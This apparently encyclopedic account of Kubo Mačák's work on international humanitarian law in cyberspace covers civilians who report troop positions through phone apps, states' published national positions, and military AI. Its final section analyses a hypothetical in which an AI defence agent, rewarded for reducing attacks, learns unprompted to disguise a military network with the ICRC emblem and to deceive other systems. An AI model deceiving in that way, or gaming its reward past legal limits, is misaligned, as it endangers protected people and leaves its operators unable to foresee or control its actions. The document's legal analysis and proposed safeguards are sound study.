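The short papers of 2023 were for diplomats. Russia had put information security on the UN's agenda in 1998, but a UN expert group did not agree until 2013 that international law applies in cyberspace. In 2015 another group listed humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction as established principles. In 2021 the last of these groups expressly linked these principles to IHL and called for more study of "how and when" they apply. In *Towards common understandings*, Mačák and Rodenhäuser (2023) introduced the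 ICRC's papers as an effort to help answer those two questions.

Mačák and Rodenhäuser explain that IHL applies to cyber operations only in an armed conflict. It clearly covers a cyber operation that supports ordinary fighting in an existing conflict, but it is less certain when cyber operations can start a conflict by themselves. They separate this issue from whether an operation breaches the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, which has a different legal test.

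On how the law applies, the papers mostly extend familiar rules to computers, starting with distinction. Under the principle of proportionality, parties must not launch a cyber attack if they expect the civilian harm, including indirect harm, to be excessive compared with the military advantage. An army planning to shut down a power station that supplies a base, for example, must also count the expected harm to patients in a hospital on the same grid. Humanity and necessity matter most where the law is unsettled, especially on whether an operation that causes no physical damage counts as an "attack".

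Mačák and Rodenhäuser offer the papers as proposals rather than final answers. This fits Mačák's 2017 argument that outsiders can propose rules but only states can make them law. The ICRC presented the papers to the UN working group in New York, whose members could act on the proposals.

### Civilians as part of the war effort

Mačák's best-known argument from his ICRC years, judging by how often his former colleagues cite it, is about civilians who join a war through their phones and computers. He and Mauro Vignati, who advised the ICRC on digital technologies of warfare, wrote a short version for general readers, *Civilianization of Digital Operations*, which Lawfare published online on 5 April 2023. *Will the centre hold?*, which makes the same argument, was published online by Cambridge University Press on 10 May.

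Civilians have always helped armies, usually by making weapons or supplying food. Mačák thinks digital technology has changed this because almost anyone with a smartphone can now contribute to operations directly, even from far away, and a government can organise thousands of people within hours. He discusses civilians who hack enemy targets, civilians who report on the enemy through an app, and companies that defend networks against enemy cyber operations.

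In the Lawfare article, he and Vignati call it "performative nudging" when a government adds a military function to an app people already use. Users know the app and need no training, and the new button itself prompts them to act. Mačák and Vignati doubt that such participation is purely voluntary. This is plausible, but they give no figures on how many users respond to the prompt.

### When does a phone user lose protection?

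Civilians have protection from attack "unless and for such time as" they directly participate in hostilities. The treaties do not define direct participation. Mačák uses the tests in the ICRC's 2009 guidance, which Denmark, France, Germany and Colombia have endorsed. An act must pass all three:

- **Threshold of harm:** it is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that have protection from attack.
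- **Direct causation:** it causes the harm directly, or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
- **Belligerent nexus:** its design is to support one party to the conflict and to harm another.

Suppose a farmer lives beside a road that enemy troops are using, and the government app she normally uses for official documents now has a button for reporting troop movements. She photographs some passing lorries and uploads the picture with its location. Mačák argues that she keeps her protection from attack because the information is general and any harm depends on what the army later decides to do with it. He compares her to a villager who answers a passing soldier's questions, which experts generally agree is not direct participation in hostilities.

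The next day an officer asks her through the app for the exact position of a rocket launcher that his artillery is about to shell, and she sends it. Her message is now part of a particular attack and she means it to help one side against the other, so it passes all three tests. The enemy may attack her while she is taking part, by physical as well as cyber means. If she had sent the same position to her neighbours so they could get away, there would be no belligerent nexus and she would keep her protection.

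The civilian regains her protection from attack once she has provided the information. The coordinates may still be on her phone, and the phone may be a military objective while they remain useful, but Mačák argues that carrying it is not participation in hostilities. An enemy who wanted to destroy the phone would therefore have to count her as a civilian when judging whether the harm was excessive. In practice, the enemy could lawfully target her only for a very short time, and the rule matters mainly because it forbids attacking her afterwards.

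A soldier who sees her holding a phone cannot know which of these things she is doing. Mačák says that a soldier in doubt must presume she is protected. The second Tallinn Manual's experts were divided on this presumption.

### The broader reading

Those experts also took a wider view of reporting, calling it an "unambiguous example" of direct participation to gather information on enemy operations by cyber means and pass it to one's own armed forces. On that view, the farmer could lose protection with her first photograph, as could any other user of the app who did the same.

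Mačák answers that this would produce absurd results. Displaced people would become targets if they told camp officials where they had seen enemy soldiers, as would a civilian air traffic controller who reported approaching warplanes. He also points to the national positions of France and Germany, which refer to tactical information for an attack, and to the 1923 Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which counted the transmission of military information "for the immediate use of a belligerent" as "hostilities".

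The examples are persuasive, but the Hague Rules support his argument less than he suggests. They never became binding, and "immediate use" is not obviously the same as use in an attack that someone has already planned. For example, a civilian who reports an incoming drone to an air-defence crew supplies information for immediate use, even though nobody was planning to shoot at that drone before the report arrived.

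The ICRC and the Geneva Academy have since gone slightly further than his example. In *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations*, Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025) quote his case of exact coordinates for a coordinated attack. They add that direct causation may exist where civilians supply the main information for an attack and the two are clearly linked in time. This would cover the drone report more easily. They agree with him that soldiers must not assume the worst about people with phones, and say that merely installing such an app is not direct participation. They consulted Mačák among other experts, but he did not draft the report.

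Mačák and Vignati admit that others may disagree with their narrow reading and that some militaries seem inclined towards a more permissive one. This puts the farmer in serious danger, because enemy soldiers will rely on their own side's interpretation when deciding whether to shoot at her. Mačák cites press coverage of a Russian soldier tried by Ukraine for war crimes as evidence that troops already target civilians they suspect of reporting positions by phone. His main answer is therefore that governments should stop drawing civilians into this position.

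### What governments owe their own civilians

Some scholars hold that a state violates the principle of distinction simply by using civilians to fight. Mačák finds this argument powerful but doubts that it has a precise legal basis. He relies instead on parties' narrower duties to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations, and to protect civilians under their control from the dangers of those operations as far as feasible. Encouraging people to do things that make them lose their protection is hard to reconcile with either duty. Mačák accepts that these duties no longer cover a civilian who is taking part in hostilities, but argues that the government still owed them to her when it asked her to take part.

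His argument about children is stronger, because the treaty rule explicitly requires parties to a conflict to do everything feasible to keep children under 15 from taking a direct part in hostilities. A reporting app can look like a game, so he suggests age restrictions. He is more cautious about human rights law. Asking unwitting people near the front for targeting information would most likely violate their right to life, but he compares milder cases to a call for volunteer firefighters. Such a call is acceptable if the state explains the danger and takes reasonable steps to reduce it.

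Greipl and colleagues advise governments to enlist any civilians they want close to the fighting, or at least to tell them the risks. Enlistment would give the farmer combatant status and its protections. It would also make her a lawful target even when she was not sending a message, so it is not clearly safer for her. Enlisting her would mainly benefit her neighbours, because the enemy would have less reason to suspect them.

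Stefan Soesanto and Wiktoria Gajos, writing in Lawfare, think such restraint is unrealistic. They point to Ukraine's use of hacktivists and foreign volunteers and argue that hopes of binding states legally in cyberspace clash with how states actually fight. A government facing invasion may well decide that the information is worth the risk. This makes Mačák's recommendation harder to carry out, but the people who send the information still face the same danger.

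### The hacker rules and the debate since he left

The ICRC's widely known rules for civilian hackers are the work of Rodenhäuser and Vignati (2023), not Mačák. Their article, *8 rules for “civilian hackers” during war*, appeared that October and linked to both of his pieces on civilians. Under the rules, hackers must, among other things, not attack civilian objects, not target hospitals and obey the rules even if the enemy does not. The article also sets out four obligations for states, including a duty to prosecute war crimes.

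The ICRC has kept working on these questions. In May 2026 it released an animated video, *Life or Death* (2026), about how sharing a technology company's services with the military makes civilians more vulnerable. In July it published a working paper on six digital threats to civilian populations and delivered a statement on international law, *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026). It published *Frequently asked questions* (2026), on AI and cyber operations in armed conflict, in October and *The protection of civilian critical infrastructure from ICT threats during armed conflict* (2026) on 3 December.

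The shared services in the May video raise a legal question that Greipl and colleagues left open in 2025. They advise companies to separate the systems that soldiers use from those that civilians use, where feasible, but think further study is needed on whether a party to a conflict has a legal duty to ensure this. They also note that states and experts still disagree about parts of the ICRC's guidance on direct participation, which Mačák relies on in his analysis of the phone app.

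## Return to Exeter since 2023: national positions and artificial intelligence in war

Mačák left the ICRC in 2023 and became Professor of International Law at the University of Exeter the same year. He still held the chair in October 2026, when the university publicised his latest article. In August 2025 he was also a Senior Fellow of the CCDCOE, according to the author note in the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict CyCon 2025 Series* (2025). His 2026 biography in the ICRC's online casebook does not mention the fellowship, perhaps only because the biography is short, and lists no newer post.

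Since his return he has worked mainly on national positions and on artificial intelligence (AI) in war.

### A guide for governments

In 2017 Mačák urged states to say publicly how they think existing law applies to cyber activities. In 2025 he published a guide to doing so, the CCDCOE's *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities*. HaystackID, a legal data services firm, lists his co-authors as Talita Dias and Ágnes Kasper, who heads the CCDCOE's Law Branch. The foreign ministries of Estonia and Japan led the project with the CCDCOE and the University of Exeter.

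In 2024 the project held regional roundtables in Addis Ababa, Singapore and Washington, DC, with 46 states taking part. Only 33 states had published a position when the Handbook came out, so at least 13 of the participants had not. Their experience is probably the most useful part of the research, since the Handbook is mainly for governments that have not yet published a position.

The Handbook takes a government through four steps, and existing positions give an idea of what each involves:

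1. **Motivation.** The government decides why it wants a position. A podcast by Estonia's e-Governance Academy, with Kasper as one of the guests, gives legal clarity and strategic posture as the usual reasons.
2. **Process.** It decides who will draft the text and whom to consult. The Czech foreign ministry, for example, had help from the national cyber security agency.
3. **Substance.** It chooses the legal questions to answer. Most states have so far avoided some of the hard ones, such as whether data is an object.
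4. **Presentation.** It chooses a form. Most positions are formal statements, typically from a foreign ministry, but the United Kingdom has also used speeches by its Attorneys General.

A two-page checklist summarises the advice. States that already have a position can use the Handbook to review it. According to HaystackID, the authors think even conflicting positions are useful because they show where states agree and disagree. That helps anyone trying to work out the law, although on disputed points it mostly shows that no rule is settled yet.

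### A missed opportunity at the UN

The authors launched the Handbook on 8 July 2025 at a side event of the UN working group on cyber security, during the group's last session in New York. Three days later the delegates adopted the group's final report by consensus and applauded. Mačák criticised the report in a comment titled *A Missed Opportunity* for the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*.

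He was judging the report as a contribution to international law, and his criticism is understandable on IHL, where after five years the group had only acknowledged that more states had expressed a view. But any text that needs every government's consent will say little about the points on which governments disagree. States had achieved more in October 2024 at the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, in which governments take part, when it adopted a resolution on protecting civilians from digital activities during armed conflicts. Mačák called that resolution unprecedented, while also discussing its limitations.

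### What is a national position worth in law?

If the UN produces so little, the positions that individual states publish matter more. Mačák examines their legal value in *The Role of National Positions*, an article for the *European Journal of International Law*. The article was online by 1 October 2026, and EJIL: Talk!'s *New Issue of EJIL (Vol. 37 (2026) No. 2)* (2026) lists it in the forthcoming issue. Maddern (2026), in *New study reveals how national cyber positions can shape the future*, reports that Mačák discussed the subject with representatives of almost 50 states. Mačák argues that national positions contain legal reasoning and legal views as well as policy.

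A position can affect the law in two ways. The first is through the interpretation of treaties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take account of any later agreement between the parties on what a treaty means, including agreement shown by their practice. For example, states dispute whether data is an "object" under Additional Protocol I. Seven have said that it is, but the Protocol has more than 170 parties, so these statements do not amount to an agreement among all of them. A court could still use them to support that reading, alongside the treaty's text and purpose.

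The second is through customary law, which binds states without a treaty. A customary rule needs a general practice that states accept as law. National positions are good evidence of acceptance because governments use them to say what they believe the law is. How far they also count as practice is less clear. States usually keep their hacking secret, so their statements about it are easier to find, but what they say may not match what they do.

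The weight of national positions is uncertain partly because no rule limits what they may contain. A government can put a firm view of existing law next to a preference about what the law should become, and a foreign court may struggle to tell them apart. Mačák mainly proposes that states say in the text what legal significance they intend it to have. He also wants them to discuss the matter in regional and global forums. He suggests that the UN's International Law Commission, an expert body that codifies international law, could work on the issue, or that the International Court of Justice could give an advisory opinion.

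The first proposal is the most practical because a government can follow it alone by adding a paragraph. Some governments may not want to, since a vague position lets them rely on their statements when useful and otherwise dismiss them as policy. The Commission and the Court could deal with this problem for all states, but either route would probably take years.

### Does silence count?

If a state fails to react to a practice over time, international law can treat its silence as evidence that it accepts the practice as law, provided it was able to react and the situation called for a reaction. In a briefing to the Council of Europe, Kasper warned that others may read a state's silence as acquiescence.

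Mačák points out that a state that publishes a position can also use it to explain how much legal weight its views should carry, while a silent state has no such document in which to explain its silence. He therefore recommends that silent states find other ways to join the debate, because otherwise they risk losing much of their influence over the law.

The loss of influence looks like the greater danger, because a court or foreign ministry looking for states' opinions will use the ones it can find. It would be hard to show that a government with few cyber lawyers had accepted a rule merely by not answering another state's general statement.

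*The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) counts 37 states that have published such positions, under a fifth of the UN's 193 members. Most are in the global North. ComplexDiscovery reported that, by early 2026, 17 of the states with positions were NATO allies. That is more than half of the alliance's 32 members, compared with about one in eight of all other UN members.

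A customary rule requires widespread and representative practice. Even if all 37 agreed on a point, their statements alone would be weak evidence of what states in general accept, and on many points most of them say nothing. The African Union's common position helps because the organisation has 55 member states, more than have published individual positions. But a joint text can include only what all the member governments were willing to sign, so it is a poor guide to what any one of them thinks about a disputed detail. Maddern says more individual positions are coming, but the total rose by only about four between the Handbook's publication and October 2026. At that pace, it would take well over a decade for most states to have one.

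### A book on AI in armed conflict

Mačák's other large project is a volume for Oxford University Press, *International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict: The AI–Cyber Interplay*. It is part of a CCDCOE research project led by Lieutenant-Colonel Nick Wobma, deputy head of the centre's Law Branch. In August 2025 Mačák described himself as the editor. By July 2026 he was co-editing the book with Wobma and Maria Tolppa, a law researcher at the centre.

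The plan was for 24 experts to write chapters in four parts, and contributors previewed each part in the Lieber Institute's 2025 series:

- **Foundations** covers the current law. Antonio Coco of the University of Essex wrote the preview.
- **Applications** covers particular uses of AI, including detention, humanitarian aid and psychological operations. Anna Greipl of the Geneva Academy wrote about software that helps commanders make decisions, and argued for rethinking the relationship between such systems and the people who use them.
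- **Cyber** covers AI in cyber operations. Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers of the Netherlands Defence Academy looked at offensive operations and the grey areas in which accountability is most at risk.
- **Compliance** covers ways to keep the use of AI within the law. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja wrote about the legal reviews that states carry out on new weapons.

Mačák expected the book to appear in 2026. Wobma, Tolppa and Mačák still called it forthcoming that July in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*.

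### Is the existing law enough?

Mačák's own views on military AI appear mainly in his introductions to the two online series. In the August 2025 introduction, he writes that AI is already changing how armies fight. His examples include Ukrainian drones that identify targets and Lavender, an Israeli system that flags suspected Hamas operatives from patterns in their daily lives. He also describes humanitarian uses, such as a UN refugee agency project that forecasts displacement, and notes the risks to personal data. He writes that international law governs, and so constrains, all military uses of AI.

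In July 2026 Wobma and colleagues wrote that AI does not make the law obsolete but "changes the conditions in which that law must operate". They asked whether states can preserve the existing rules by interpreting them or need new norms, and said that their contributors gave different answers.

Coco, in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025), describes a prevailing consensus among states that existing law applies to military AI. He adds that this agreement does not solve the practical problems. A system that learns may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the result.

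Some contributors look for solutions in existing rules. Marco Roscini argues that common article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect the Conventions and ensure respect for them, also applies to how states design, test and buy AI systems. Goussac and Liivoja want legal review to continue throughout a system's life, which makes sense for software that changes after its first review. Jimena Viveros goes further, arguing that the same AI technology serves civilian and military purposes, which is a problem for institutions that keep the two apart. She explores whether more integrated governance is necessary.

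In 2021, while Mačák was working there, the ICRC recommended new rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. It called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, a ban on using any autonomous weapon against people, and regulation of the rest. The first ban largely repeats existing law, which forbids weapons whose effects an attacker cannot limit. The second would be new, because an army may currently attack enemy soldiers with an autonomous weapon if it can do so with the care the law requires. The ICRC would forbid this however accurate the weapon became.

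States have been discussing a possible instrument in a UN expert group since 2016. According to Coco, the May 2025 draft would ban autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects their operators cannot anticipate or control as IHL requires. He does not mention a ban on targeting people. The group was aiming for consensus by 2026.

Mačák has not said in these introductions whether he wants a treaty on military AI. This is more cautious than his 2017 article on cyberspace, where he asked states to make binding rules. It may not mean that he has changed his mind about treaties, since an editor introducing other people's arguments has reason to hold back.

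### A defence agent that poses as the Red Cross

In September 2026 the Cyber Law Toolkit added Scenario 38, which is set during an international armed conflict. An AI agent defending a computer network misuses protected indicators, the signs that mark what an enemy must not attack. The existing rules apply, but nobody has decided to break them. Maddern lists the legal issues as misuse of these indicators, perfidy, and whether the agent's autonomy and the lack of foreseeability affect the state's responsibility.

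Mačák may not have written the analysis, since the 2026 update was open to outside proposals, according to the University of Exeter's *Award-winning cyber law resource has 2025 update* (2025). Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, and Adriaan Wiese, who runs a defence technology company, had already examined a very similar problem in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025).

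Suppose an army trains an agent by trial and error, rewarding it for reducing successful attacks on a military network. The agent learns from past data that attackers seldom target the ICRC, so it makes the network look like an ICRC system, including the emblem, without being told to impersonate anyone. Kwik and Wiese consider this feasible because such agents can already set up decoys, but they don't cite a case of it happening.

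How the law treats the disguise depends on whose identity the agent borrows:

| Identity | Lawful if the agent only hides the network? |
|---|---|
| ICRC, with its emblem | No |
| Civilian | Probably yes, much like camouflage |
| Enemy armed forces | Disputed |

The dispute over enemy identities is about whether the law forbids them only in support of an attack or also to shield military operations.

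Kwik and Wiese argue that it makes no difference that the operators neither intended nor foresaw the misuse of the ICRC emblem. They quote a commentary under which improper use is a breach "whether or not deception was consummated", but this means only that the deception need not succeed. The text of Article 38 of Additional Protocol I supports their view better. It forbids "improper use" of the red cross emblem without mentioning intent, then forbids parties to "misuse deliberately" certain other signs, such as the flag of truce. If the agent had faked one of those other signs, the operators' ignorance might well matter.

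It is also unclear what counts as an indicator online. A web page showing a red cross is an easy case, but an internet address or metadata that merely suggests the ICRC is harder, because the drafters had visible signs in mind. The dispute about data has a similar origin.

Misuse is perfidy only if a party invites the enemy's confidence that someone or something has legal protection, intends to betray that confidence, and kills, injures or captures an enemy by doing so. An agent that only hides a network causes none of this harm. Perfidy becomes a serious question if the army uses the attacker's restraint to strike back and hurts people. Even then, somebody must have intended the betrayal, which is difficult to show if no human knew about the disguise.

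The attacker may also be an AI system. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* would still call it perfidy if one system deliberately feigns protected status to make another hold back, intending to exploit this for an attack. Others think that only a human can have the confidence that the rule protects. Kwik and Wiese say that for simple misuse of the emblem, it probably makes no difference who or what is deceived.

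A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaks a rule. A 2026 article in Alternatives Humanitaires applies the ordinary rule that armed forces are organs of the state, so what they do with the aid of AI is the state's conduct. The agent's autonomy does not change this, since the army chose to deploy it. If the ban on misusing the emblem does not require intent, the state is responsible as soon as the false emblem appears. Prosecuting an individual operator would be much harder, because war crimes normally require intent and knowledge.

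Foreseeability matters more for rules that depend on the harm a state causes. *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (International Law Blog, 2026) separates the question of whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct from the question of whether the link was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. An army that deploys such an agent today will struggle to call this kind of deception unforeseeable, since lawyers have described it in public.

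Kwik and Wiese suggest that developers train the agent with limits on the signs, domains and addresses it may imitate, although they admit this is technically difficult. They also recommend that protected organisations adopt secure digital markers. The ICRC has developed a marker that uses certificates, which an agent would be very unlikely to fake, and has tested it at a CCDCOE exercise.
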